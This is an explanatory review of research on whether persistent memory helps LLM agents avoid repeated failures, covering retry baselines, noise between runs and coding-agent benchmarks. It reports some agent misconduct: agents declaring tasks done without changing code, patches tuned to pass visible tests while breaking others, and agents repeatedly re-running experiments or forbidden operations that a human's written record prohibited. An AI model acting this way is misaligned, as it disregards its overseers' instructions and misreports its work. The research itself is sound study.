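# Persistent memory in LLM agents: whether it reduces repeated failures, and what it costs

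## What persistent memory is and how to tell whether it helps

A language model produces text in response to whatever is in its *context window*, the stretch of text and images it can take in at once. In an AI agent, the model works in steps. It chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. The software around the model, its *harness*, supplies the tools and instructions. Persistent memory is an addition to the harness. It consists of information from past attempts that is stored outside the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and remains available in later sessions. People who build agents want memory to stop an agent from failing the same way twice. Testing whether it does is harder than it looks.

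Without memory, an agent brings to each attempt its weights, its tools, the harness's standing instructions and the task, and nothing else. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe this as the usual design: the agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, delivers a result and resets, and everything it found out along the way is gone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put it in a line that VentureBeat quoted: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." An agent in this position does not know that it has failed, or even that there was an earlier attempt. (Half-finished files in its workspace might give it a hint, so a careful experiment restores the workspace too.)

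Memory lets an agent start an attempt with information from an earlier one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, defines memory as the ability to "persist, organize, and selectively recall information across interactions". Much of the difficulty is in choosing what to recall.

### The memory cycle

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the idea for language agents. Its agent's weights never changed. Instead, after each failed attempt, the agent wrote a *failure note*, a short text on what had gone wrong, and it read its recent notes before trying again.

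AlfWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores by typing commands and reading replies. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then came to desk 1, where the reply listed both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug and left to look for a lamp. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the agent tried twice to switch one on there, and failed.

The first step was recording, in which the harness kept the *trajectory*, the full record of commands and replies. The second was selection. A model read the trajectory and wrote a few sentences explaining that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The harness stored this note where the reset would not erase it. The third step was retrieval, which means choosing which stored items to show the model. This was trivial here because Shinn and colleagues kept only the last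 few notes on the same task and showed the agent all of them. A store that spans many tasks needs a search. For example, one system in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) extracts memories automatically at every step and fetches the ten most relevant ones for the next. The last step was use. On its second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and finished the task.

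That note made a poor diagnosis in attributing the failure to the order of the search, since the agent again picked up the mug first on the successful attempt. What helped was knowing where the lamp stood. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that selection is difficult because it requires deciding what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. Ding and colleagues warn that, during retrieval, an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the search ranks it higher. Some harnesses therefore add an offline review between sessions, which Anthropic calls dreaming, to correct and reorganise the notes.

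Reflexion's results were mixed, as later results have been. With notes, the agent solved 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 rounds. The same agent retrying without notes also improved, but only until the sixth or seventh round. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the notes gave no significant advantage, and they observed that the notes were unhelpful. The AlfWorld runs used GPT-3, so the size of these effects can't be used to predict how much notes would help current agents.

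### What an agent can store

Persistent memory can take forms other than a written note. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) orders the field by how abstract the memory is, from faithful records of what happened, to reflections on those records, to general strategies drawn from many records.

The raw trajectory is the most concrete form of memory. It omits nothing the agent did or read, but it is long, and the model has to find the mistake again each time it reads it. A failure note is short and quick to reread, but only as useful as its diagnosis. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a written reflection to the latest trajectory gave 8 points more than the trajectory alone.

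A reusable program or procedure is more abstract. In the household, it might be a routine for carrying any object to a known lamp and switching the lamp on. Such routines usually come from successes and save the agent from working out the steps again. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may replay a procedure from one success in a situation it no longer fits.

Screenshots preserve details that written descriptions tend to omit, such as the position of a button or the arrangement of pieces on a board. But the model still has to interpret the image, and if it misread the screen the first time, it may misread the stored copy too.

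### What does not count as memory

Experiments do not always separate memory from other techniques that carry information forward. Anthropic defines memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press report by 机器之心. The definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction.

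A longer context window lets a model read more at once, but it doesn't determine what to keep, and its contents are lost when the session ends. The difference between long context and persistent memory can be small in practice. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control a simulated robot arm. The "history" in its main comparison is a single session that continues through up to three attempts, with every message and image still in it. That measures how much a record of failure helps when nothing has to be selected or retrieved. *LEAF* also includes a harness, RPent, that carries concise factual archives into fresh sessions. With the same model, RPent solved 84.2% of cases within three attempts, against 75.0% for the continuing session. But RPent also requires the agent to change a named physical choice on each retry, so the improvement can't be attributed to the archive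 alone.

Compaction replaces the older part of a running session with a summary so that the session can continue. The Agentic AI Foundation's explainer *Agent memory* calls the summary a lossy boundary and notes that OpenClaw, an agent program, can prompt the agent to save important details to memory files before it compacts. In that setup, the files serve as the memory rather than the summary.

A stored note leaves the model unchanged, whereas training alters the weights and so changes the model's behaviour on every task. Anyone can read, edit or delete the note. This makes experiments easier, because an experimenter can erase the stored notes and use the same agent as its own control.

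### Code-based and interface-based agents

Agents differ in how they act and what they perceive, and both may affect how memory can help them. A *code-based agent* writes and runs code or commands and reads the text output, often an error message that identifies the faulty line. An *interface-based agent* clicks, types and drags in a graphical interface.

Interface-based agents receive different kinds of input. In the WebShop tests in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads the shop as text and buys a product with a command such as click[buy now], so it does not have to locate the button. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a set of long visual puzzles, the agent receives a screenshot of the board. An agent that sees only pixels also has to handle *grounding*, which means turning an intended action into the right position on the screen.

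The difference affects which faults a note could fix. Any agent that can read can use the note "The lamp is on desk 1." But if an agent knows which button it wants and clicks slightly beside it, a note advising more care won't help it find the right coordinates. Success on a text version of a website is therefore weak evidence about agents that work from pixels. The robot agents of Xie and colleagues fall between the two types because they issue commands through tools but depend on camera images.

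### Why a better second attempt proves little

If an agent fails, writes a note, and then succeeds on a second try, the note may not be the reason. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second run can go differently even without a note. Xie and colleagues distinguish *slips* from *traps*. A slip is an error such as a missed grasp, which repeating the same plan may well fix. In a trap, the plan itself is wrong, so repeating it doesn't help, as when an agent keeps trying to turn a key clockwise that only turns counterclockwise.

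Retrying without memory fixes many failures. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) analysed recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 software repair tasks, with no information passed between runs. The agent completed 59.7% of tasks in one attempt and 70.0% within four. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), retries with no record of the failure fixed about 30% of the bugs the agent had previously failed to fix.

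Experiments need a *reset baseline*, in which the same agent does the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. For retries, Bai and colleagues start every condition from the same first attempt. If it fails, one agent receives notes and the other receives nothing. On WebShop, the agent using GLM-4.7-FlashX solved 33 of 100 shopping goals on the first attempt (calculated from the reported recovery rates). Within six attempts, it solved 46 with Reflexion's notes and 50 without notes, so its improvement over the first attempt is not evidence that the notes helped. With GPT-5.4 nano, the agent solved 28 on the first attempt, and within six attempts it solved 39 without notes and 55 with them. Across six combinations of model and environment, Reflexion beat the baseline in four and did worse in two, and only the 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

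Comparing the success rate on retries with the rate on first attempts is no better, because failed tasks tend to be harder. In Huang's example, half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, so the first attempt solves half of them. Nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so an unchanged agent would solve only 18% of the failed tasks on a retry. An agent with memory that solved 25% would seem to do much worse than on its first attempts, although it did 7 percentage points better than it would have without memory.

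A study also can't use another study's baseline, because the gain from retrying without notes varies between studies. Shinn and colleagues reported that retries without notes recovered none of the failed Wikipedia questions. In the same kind of test with GPT-4o-mini, Bai and colleagues found that the agent without notes improved from 36% to 50% over five attempts, while the agent that was always given its notes finished at 49%.

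None of this makes the baseline a low bar that memory never clears. On the robot tasks that restart from the same scene, GPT-6 Astra went from 45% on the first attempt to 62% within three attempts when each retry began afresh, and to 86% when it kept its history. Those tasks consist of deliberate traps, which is where one would expect a record of the failure to be worth most. (Equal attempts are also not equal cost, since writing and rereading memory uses *tokens*, the units of text in which models read and write and by which providers charge.)

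### Success and repeated failure

The builders of memory wanted the agent to stop making the same mistake, which is not quite the same as succeeding more often. A *repeated failure* is a later attempt that fails in the same way as an earlier one. Counting repeated failures requires a rule for what "the same way" means.

Bai and colleagues count only exact repeats of the whole action sequence, which is easy to check but certainly too strict. When robot agents tested by Xie and colleagues missed the hidden cause of a failure, about half the time they blamed a slip and adjusted speed, force or distance, so they repeated the same mistake with different actions. *LongPuzzleBench* uses a better rule for its puzzles, counting a failure as repeated only if the same certified mechanism recurs, not if the board merely looks similar.

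An invented example shows why success and repetition should be reported in separate columns. An agent has failed 100 tasks once each. It retries each task twice from the same starting state, once without memory and once with it.

| Outcome of the retry | Without memory | With memory | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solves the task | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Repeats the old error | 48 | 30 | −18 |
| Fails in a new way | 32 | 44 | +12 |

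Repeated failures fell by 18 points, but success rose by only 6, and new failures rose by the other 12. A study that counted only repeated failures could correctly report that memory removed more than a third of them, and one that counted only solved tasks could correctly report a modest gain. A new failure may be progress if it brings the agent closer to a solution, or it may mean that the agent abandoned a sound plan because of a bad note, and the table doesn't show which. Continual-ARC, whose puzzles return after a gap, expresses learning as a share, but a study of repeated failure should report at least the counts of successes, repeated failures and new failures.

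The 6 points are also a net figure, which can hide many gains and losses that cancel out. On AlfWorld, Bai and colleagues found that an agent that always saw its notes solved 15 tasks that the agent without notes failed, but failed 13 that the agent without notes solved.

Their AlfWorld runs show the same pattern as the invented table. The agent repeated a failed action sequence exactly in 10.9% of later attempts when it saw its notes and in 37.6% when the harness withheld them. Across all the conditions they ran, none of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, so avoiding them had some value. Of the 704 attempts that changed the sequence, 137 succeeded.

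## Retrying a failed bug fix with and without a record of the failure

Software repair suits this kind of experiment because the experimenter can check each fix with tests and restore the broken code exactly before each retry. Ye, Zhou and colleagues did both in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, an October 2026 study.

Ye and colleagues took 75 bugs from 12 Python projects. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, received the public report of each bug and the output of the tests that expose it. It had at most eight responses, and in each it could run a shell command, run the tests or declare the task done. They ran six first attempts per bug, of which 181 failed, across 52 of the bugs. They then retried every failure five times from the original code, changing only what the harness added to the prompt.

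- The plain retry got nothing extra.
- The transcript retry got a shortened record of what the agent had done and how the tests had ended.
- For the lesson retry, the same model read that transcript and wrote a failure note under fixed headings, such as suspected files, root cause and next steps.
- The digest retry got a list of failing tests, error lines and changed files, which a script compiled without any model.
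- The last retry got the lesson and the digest together.

Every record began with a notice that an earlier attempt had failed and that the workspace was back in its original state. A follow-up therefore added retries in which the agent received only this notice.

In one failed attempt to fix a bug in the web framework Tornado, the agent declared the task done without changing any files. The digest contained the failing test, its error line and an empty list of changed files. The lesson attributed the bug to an inverted check in a specific file and function. All five retries fixed the bug, including the one with no record of the failure.

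### Higher pass rates that could be chance

| Record given to the retry | Failures fixed | Difference from plain retry, in points (95% interval) | Retries that edited no source file | Fixes that failed other tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29.8% | | 30.9% | 3 of 54 |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) | 13.8% | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) | 17.8% | 3 of 67 |
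| Digest | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) | 21.0% | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) | 21.5% | 16 of 72 |

Every record raised the pass rate, and one of the four intervals excludes zero. But if no record had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the four would still pass the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Ye and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the record made no difference.) The lesson with the digest had the smallest p-value, about 0.04 when calculated back from the corrected value of 0.17. The other three corrected values were between 0.24 and 0.33.

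The experiment was too small to distinguish a modest gain from none, so it is far from showing that the records were useless. The transcript's interval runs from a slight loss to a gain of almost 19 points, enough to raise the plain retry's success rate by more than half. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed in any of the five retries and 17 were fixed in all five, so only 101 could show a difference between the conditions. Several failures on the same bug also provide less evidence than the same number on different bugs. Ye and colleagues estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gain would require 106 to 210 bugs with failures, and they had 52.

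Problems with the harness interrupted the experiment, and the researchers looked at the results for the first 46 bugs. On those bugs, retries with the transcript did 18.6 points better than plain retries, with a corrected p-value of 0.007. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have reported a large and statistically significant gain. On the remaining 29 bugs, retries with the transcript did 5.9 points worse.

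When the experiment was repeated with the larger GPT-5.4, there were only 85 failures to retry. Including the transcript raised the success rate by a similar amount, 10.6 points above the 43.5% for retries without it, but the interval ran from −8.9 to +29.3 points.

The notice alone did little. In fresh retries of 156 of GPT-5.4 mini's failures, the agent fixed 28% with no record, 31% with the notice, 37% with the lesson and 43% with the transcript. Of that follow-up's twelve planned comparisons, only the 12.2-point gap between the transcript and the notice (interval +4.2 to +20.0) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4's fix rate was 7 points lower with the notice than with no record, again within the noise. So the transcript probably helps because of its contents, and not just because it shows that an earlier attempt failed.

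A record of the failure might still help by containing advice that the agent could have had from the start. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tests this with small models that write programs for robots. When given template-based feedback on the failure, the models recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for plain resampling. In a separate comparison, however, a fixed prompt that included guidance from the first attempt achieved about the same overall success as feedback, with fewer tokens per solved task. Ye and colleagues did not test such a prompt, so their gains, if real, may partly reflect better instructions.

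### More edits, and more broken tests

The clearest change was in how often the agent edited a source file. Of the 181 plain retries, 56 ended without an edit, and in 22 of those the agent declared the task done. With the transcript, 25 retries ended without an edit, 4 of them with such a declaration. This is the experiment's closest measure of repeated failure, since 81 of the 181 original failures had also ended without an edit. Ye and colleagues found the pattern only after looking at the data, then made it the main hypothesis when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4. In that repetition, the transcript increased the share of retries with an edit by 14.1 percentage points, but the lesson did not clearly do so.

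The records did not lead the agent to better places in the code. Whatever the record, at least 94% of the retries that edited anything edited a correct file, meaning one that the real fix also changes. Of the retries that edited a correct file, 44.3% passed without a record and 46.4% passed with the transcript. Most of the transcript's apparent gain therefore comes from more retries attempting a fix. Accurate lessons helped so little because retries that made edits nearly always found a correct file anyway. The lessons named a correct file in 92.8% of failures, but retries whose lesson listed a correct file first passed 37.6% of the time, against 34.8% for the rest. The lesson did 1.7 points worse than the transcript it summarised (−8.7 to +4.9), and writing it took an extra model call.

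Some of this may be due to the tight budget, since an agent limited to eight responses can easily run out. GPT-5.4 ended without making an edit less often even in plain retries, so there was less for a record to improve.

A fix that passes the tests that expose a bug can still fail other tests. Ye and colleagues ran each successful fix against its project's full test suite and counted those that failed a test the official fix passes. These were 3 of 54 fixes from plain retries, 3 of 67 from retries with the lesson, 11 of 71 with the transcript, and 16 of 72 with the lesson and digest. If those fixes no longer count as successes, the transcript's gain over plain retries shrinks from 9.4 to 5.0 points and the combined record's from 9.9 to 2.8, while the lesson's stays at 7.2. One explanation is that an agent that sees exactly how its last patch failed the visible tests writes the next patch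 to satisfy those tests. But the counts are small, and some of the broken tests check only code formatting or timing. Without those tests, the gains from the transcript and the lesson are almost equal, at 6.1 and 6.7 points.

### A reminder within one long task

An agent can also forget before a task ends. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested a coding agent running on Gemma 4 31B, a small model. The agent's harness compacts the conversation once a prompt reaches 14,336 tokens. In earlier runs, 53 of 83 exact repeats of a command, a file read or a question had come after a compaction, which suggested that the agent was redoing forgotten work. A second agent, the explorer, searched the code and reported back. Renor added a reminder that showed the coding agent the explorer's latest answer again, up to 15 lines, after every compaction.

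The agent kept nothing from one task to the next, so the test covers a reminder within a long task, not notes kept across sessions. The agent could also write its own notes, but did so in only six runs in the first 48 tasks.

The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. Repeated actions didn't measurably change either, with 0.30 more per compaction with the reminder (interval −4.50 to +5.98). A few runs badly distort that count. In two of them, the agent kept resubmitting the same finished patch, 441 more times in one and 385 in the other.

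The treatment was also weak. The explorer had often produced nothing by the time a compaction came, and on the first 48 tasks the harness had something to reinsert at only 47% of compactions on one set of machines and 65% on another. The reminder and its instructions added about 2,000 tokens to every request, which left less room before the next compaction. On the first set of machines, compactions rose from 23 to 45 with the reminder.

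### How far identical runs differ

Renor ran the tasks in two sets and decided on the second after seeing the results of the first. Renor also ran the agent without the reminder twice on the first set. In the table, A is the run named first in each row and B is the run named second.

| Comparison (A against B) | Tasks | Solved by A | Solved by B | Only A | Only B | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
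| Reminder against none, first set | 48 | 29 | 25 | 5 | 1 | +8.3 points |
| Reminder against none, second set | 50 | 18 | 23 | 1 | 6 | −10.0 points |
| Reminder against none, both sets | 98 | 47 | 48 | 6 | 7 | −1.0 point |
| None (second run) against none (first run) | 48 | 28 | 25 | 6 | 3 | +6.3 points |

In a paired comparison, only the tasks that one run solves and the other fails are evidence for either side. If the reminder has no effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either run. The first set has six such tasks, which split 5 to 1, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. For the 1-to-6 split in the second set, the probability is 12.5%. Someone who ran only one set might have concluded that reminders help, if it was the first, or do harm, if it was the second.

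The last row compares two runs of the same agent, both without a reminder, so it measures the noise directly. Nine of 48 tasks changed outcome, and the second run scored 6.3 points higher. If each of nine changes is equally likely to go either way, the difference in tasks solved has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 tasks, or 6.25 points. An effect must be about 2.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual significance threshold. That is nearly 18 points with 48 tasks and about 12 with 98, and halving the detectable effect takes four times as many tasks.

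Finding no effect is therefore different from having too few tasks to detect one, and the interval helps to tell them apart. Renor's interval for all 98 tasks runs from −8.3 to +6.3 points, so a 10-point gain from this reminder is unlikely, but a 5-point gain is possible. Ye and colleagues' interval for the transcript easily includes 10 points. Neither experiment shows that the effect is zero, but Renor's sets a much lower upper limit on the benefit.

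Such noise also appears in setups other than small models on rented machines. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 repair tasks. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Two runs at that setting produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Their first searches differed, and only the second run fixed the bug. In *WatchPoint* (2026), also at temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks changed outcome between two runs of one model, as did 12.7% of 820 tasks with another model.

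Averaging several runs makes comparisons between agents more reliable, but detecting small differences takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical amount of noise, detecting a 5-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Comparing agents on a single task takes many more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve one program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. When pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

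More runs of the same tasks also can't show how an agent would do on other tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a benchmark score as

Var(score) = (1/N) × (σ² + w/R)

where N is the number of tasks, R the number of runs of each, σ² the variance in difficulty between tasks, and w the average variance between runs of one task. More runs shrink only w/R, whereas more tasks shrink both terms. On 99 programming problems, unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. That limit applies to one agent's score. In a paired comparison much of the difficulty cancels out, because both conditions face the same tasks, so reruns are worth more there. They still can't make up for 52 bugs when the effect of memory varies from bug to bug.

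### Having a record and obeying it

Both experiments measured whether a record helps on average. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a field report from Amazon, describes agents that acted against a correct record. It covers twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation system. The experiments used AutoResearch, a method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a model edits a training script, runs it, keeps the change if a score improves, and starts again. A file carried instructions and findings from one run to the next.

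In one of the two systems, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model fit its training data too closely. The file contained the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". The agent still tested 100 epochs at least six times across several runs, reasoning that the context was different, and it failed each time. A human maintained that file, so a bad diagnosis by the agent can't explain the repeated tests. In the other system, agents wasted about five experiments of 9 to 19 hours each on settings already recorded as failures.

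The agent gained nothing from testing old failures again here, though doing so can be sensible when a design change may have made the old result obsolete. Chandran and colleagues believe the file made such repeats rarer but didn't end them. They didn't run the agent without the file for comparison, so the six repeats can't show how many it prevented. They blame the repeats on limited context, missing memory of negative results and a tendency to rationalise, but they tested none of these explanations. Missing memory doesn't fit the 100-epoch case, where the negative result was in the file.

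An agent can fail to use a record at several stages. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) separates these stages for assistants that remember their users, such as one that has a record of a user's pollen allergy but still proposes a spring picnic in an open field. The test first gives the agent the relevant passage from the old conversation. If that fixes the answer, retrieval had failed. If only a plain statement of the allergy fixes it, the agent had failed to extract the fact from the passage. If neither fixes it, the agent had the fact but failed to apply it. Nobody ran this test on the Amazon agents, though the wording of their instruction left little to extract. In multi-agent systems, a lesson may also never reach the agent that needs it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) lists this as a common way for autonomous research systems to restate a failure without changing the next plan.

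Agents comply unevenly with written instructions in general. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the standing instructions in real software projects with the code that agents then wrote. Across 2,053 checkable instructions, average compliance was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others almost never. The measurement is rough, since only 71% of a sample of the scripts used to check compliance worked correctly, and finished code doesn't show whether an agent followed an instruction such as "run the linter".

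Agents do follow some records closely. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explore many versions of a machine-learning program in parallel branches, none of which knows what errors the others have hit. They gave all branches a shared list of commands that crash, with working replacements where known, and included it in the prompt whenever the agent wrote new code. The share of program versions that hit an already known bug fell from 46% to 7.8%. When they instead inserted a misleading analysis of the data, one of the same agents acknowledged it in 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of input variables in 5%, though ignoring a misleading analysis may be good judgement. A crash caused by an outdated command is the same in every branch, and the list offered something else to do, whereas "Do not re-test" offers no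 alternative and an agent can always argue that a different model might cope with 100 epochs. That difference may explain the contrast, but no experiment here isolates it.

Following the record is harmful when the record is wrong. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reexamined old logs of Reflexion with GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlfWorld, the simulated household. In 16 of the 50 tasks that had needed notes, the agent kept writing nearly the same note, and none of those 121 notes named the object that the task was about. When one task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. With memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, after earlier needing seven and eight attempts, but still failed the other 14. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object every time but also solved only two. Other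 records are accurate but still misleading, for example when the failure notes in *LongPuzzleBench* list what the agent tried but not why it failed, or when agents in *MemDev-Bench* (2026) apply an old solution without checking that it fits the new task.

When a rule is certain, the harness can enforce it instead of relying on the agent to comply. In Amazon's more expensive system, one agent at first reviewed each training script and described the faults to the agent that wrote it. The writing agent reintroduced the same forbidden file operation six times in four experiments. Chandran and colleagues replaced the reviewer with an agent that corrects each script before it runs. The new agent fixed 14 bugs on its first use, and the system lost no further experiments to miscommunication between its agents.

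## Gains and new errors when coding agents consult past work

When an agent retries a failed fix, it reads a record of the same bug. After months on one software project, though, an agent has records of many other tasks, few of them relevant to the current one. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether such records help, using the real histories of open-source projects.

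### Project histories without the answer

The target tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of software tasks. Each task asks the agent to resolve an issue that developers once resolved with a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code. For each target, Chen and colleagues looked for earlier pull requests in the same project. They followed links from the target's pull request and its issues, up to two steps away, and traced the history of every file the fix changed. They kept only pull requests that were merged or closed before the target's was opened. Human reviewers then removed those that gave away the solution.

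A language model graded how much each earlier pull request would help with the target task, and three engineers checked every grade and changed about one in eight. A strongly related pull request might share the target's root cause or contain a pattern the agent could reuse. A weakly related one offers background, and an unrelated one offers nothing useful, even if it touches the same file. The researchers then turned each pull request into a task an agent can attempt, with tests and the code as it stood at the time. This produced 4,869 earlier tasks for 555 targets. The experiments use the 344 targets from SWE-bench Verified, all in Python.

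The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With web access and no memory, it solved 93% of the targets, because it often found the original fix online. The rate fell to 73% when the researchers blocked search engines, code-hosting sites and the project's version history.

In each test, the agent worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system built its store. The researchers then froze the store and ran the agent on the target three times. The *relevant* history held 3 to 10 related tasks. The *noisy* history added unrelated ones, for 7 to 21 in all, and the *repository* history added recent work from the same project instead, for 13 to 35. Chen and colleagues compared five memory systems:

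- A-Mem has the agent write notes, which a model links to related notes.
- Mem0 extracts short facts from the agent's messages and from selected evidence, such as the paths of changed files.
- MemOS extracts structured records, each with a statement, tags and the messages it came from.
- Supermemory keeps session transcripts and extracts single facts from them, marking which facts update or extend others.
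- Claude-Mem has a model describe what the agent's tool calls revealed and summarise progress.

In a further condition, the agent received the full trajectories of all the earlier tasks, with no selection or compression.

### Modest gains, mostly within files the agent already finds

In three trial runs without memory, the agent failed 133 of the 344 target tasks at least twice. Some of those failures were bad luck, so Chen and colleagues ran the agent without memory three more times to set the baseline. It solved 35.3% of the 133 tasks, up from at most a third in the trial runs.

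| Share of the 133 tasks solved | Relevant history | Noisy history | Repository history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 35.3% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Full trajectories | 39.1% | 37.3% | 39.6% |
| A-Mem | 40.4% | 38.1% | 41.6% |
| Mem0 | 40.1% | 38.1% | 41.1% |
| MemOS | 36.8% | 37.3% | 35.3% |
| Supermemory | 40.6% | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude-Mem | 41.6% | 40.1% | 42.6% |

To separate gains from losses, the researchers paired each of the three runs with memory with each of the three without it, giving nine pairs per task. *Rescue* is the share of pairs in which only the run with memory succeeds, and *Harm* is the share in which only the run without memory succeeds. The change in the success rate is Rescue minus Harm. For example, if the agent solves a task in one of three runs without memory and two of three with it, Rescue is 4/9 and Harm is 1/9, so the success rate rises by 3/9, from 1/3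 to 2/3.

Across the memory systems, Rescue ranged from 9.9% to 13.2% and Harm from 4.8% to 9.9%. Both would be above zero even if memory had no effect, since identical runs often differ. With the repository history, Claude-Mem had a Rescue of 12.1% (interval 8.9 to 15.5) and a Harm of 4.8% (3.2 to 6.7). This result is hard to attribute to noise, even though it was the best of fifteen.

Of the 133 tasks, the agent failed 68 in all three baseline runs. With memory, it solved 7.8% to 13.7% of these per run, or about five to nine tasks. Chen and colleagues consider gains on these tasks easier to attribute to memory. But the baseline is zero because only tasks the agent had failed every time were included, and a fourth run without memory would probably have solved some of them too.

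Memory rarely helped the agent find the right files. On the same 68 tasks, the agent without memory already changed 74% of the files that the official fix changes, and only 2 of the 18 combinations of record and history did better. Thirteen of the 18 increased the share of exact edit locations that matched the official fix, but by at most 4.1 points over the 18.4% reached without memory. The share of bug-exposing tests that passed rose from 18% to between 23% and 29%. In Ye and colleagues' retries of failed fixes, there was also little room for memory to improve how well the agent found files.

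In a wider test, Chen and colleagues ran 29 other memory systems once each on 150 of the targets, giving them the relevant history. The systems solved 49.5% of the targets on average (calculated from the individual results), compared with 47.8% without memory, and seven did worse than that. The best system solved 79 targets, only four more than a simple text search over a database of past work.

The memory systems barely changed the number of tokens and steps needed to solve a task. On the 133 tasks, agents with these systems used 5.8 to 6.7 million input tokens and 166 to 190 steps per task, while the agent without memory took 185 steps. Full trajectories raised the input to 16.3 million tokens with the relevant history and 32.9 million with the repository history, but cut the steps to 142 and 113, respectively. With full trajectories, the agent searched and read less, perhaps because they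 preserved details the summaries left out. None of these figures includes the tokens the systems used to build their stores.

### Old solutions that mislead the agent

Memory can also make an agent fail a task that it would otherwise have solved. Chen and colleagues chose 50 targets that the agent had solved at least twice in the trial runs. In fresh runs, the agent without memory solved 94.0% of them. The five memory systems averaged 94.9% with the relevant history, 93.5% with the noisy history and 93.3% with the repository history. The drop from 94.0% to 93.3% is one more failure in 150 runs, so these averages alone are weak evidence of harm.

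The researchers therefore read the failed trajectories. Of the tasks they tested with memory, the agent had solved 76 in all three baseline runs. They blamed memory for a failure on these tasks only if it had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit, and they found 115 such failures. Each task was run three times with every combination of five systems and three histories, so these failures make up about 3.4% of 3,420 runs. The attribution rests on the researchers' reading, since they did not rerun the failed attempts without the suspect memory.

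The paper sorts the failures into four overlapping types. The examples below are invented but start from a real task in the paper. The Python library xarray has a function, `where`, that keeps or replaces values in an array according to a condition. The agent had to add an option to preserve the array's metadata, such as its units. Its first edit made existing methods lose metadata by default, a test failed, and the agent restored the old default. Suppose its memory now holds the lesson "preserve metadata unless the user says otherwise".

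- A *compatibility mismatch* occurs when the lesson rests on an assumption that doesn't hold for the new task. The agent adds the same option to an operation that should drop metadata by default, and makes it preserve metadata.
- *Misapplied transfer* puts an old solution in the wrong component or stage. Metadata disappears when a user saves an array to disk, and the agent changes the calculation code instead of the code that writes the file.
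- *Scope expansion* takes an old solution further than the task requires. The issue asks for the option in one function, but the agent adds it to every similar function and breaks one that worked.
- In a *failure to revise*, the agent keeps an edit that memory suggested after the evidence has turned against it. A test shows that the new operation must drop metadata, and the agent rewrites the surrounding code while leaving the wrong default in place.

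Misapplied transfer was the most common type of error with every history, especially the noisy history. It often happened after the agent had found the correct files. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent with the relevant history, so filtering out unrelated tasks would not prevent them. A closely related task may even make them more likely, because its solution looks as if it should fit. Failure to revise was the rarest type and occurred most often with the repository history.

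### Copying the output of similar cases

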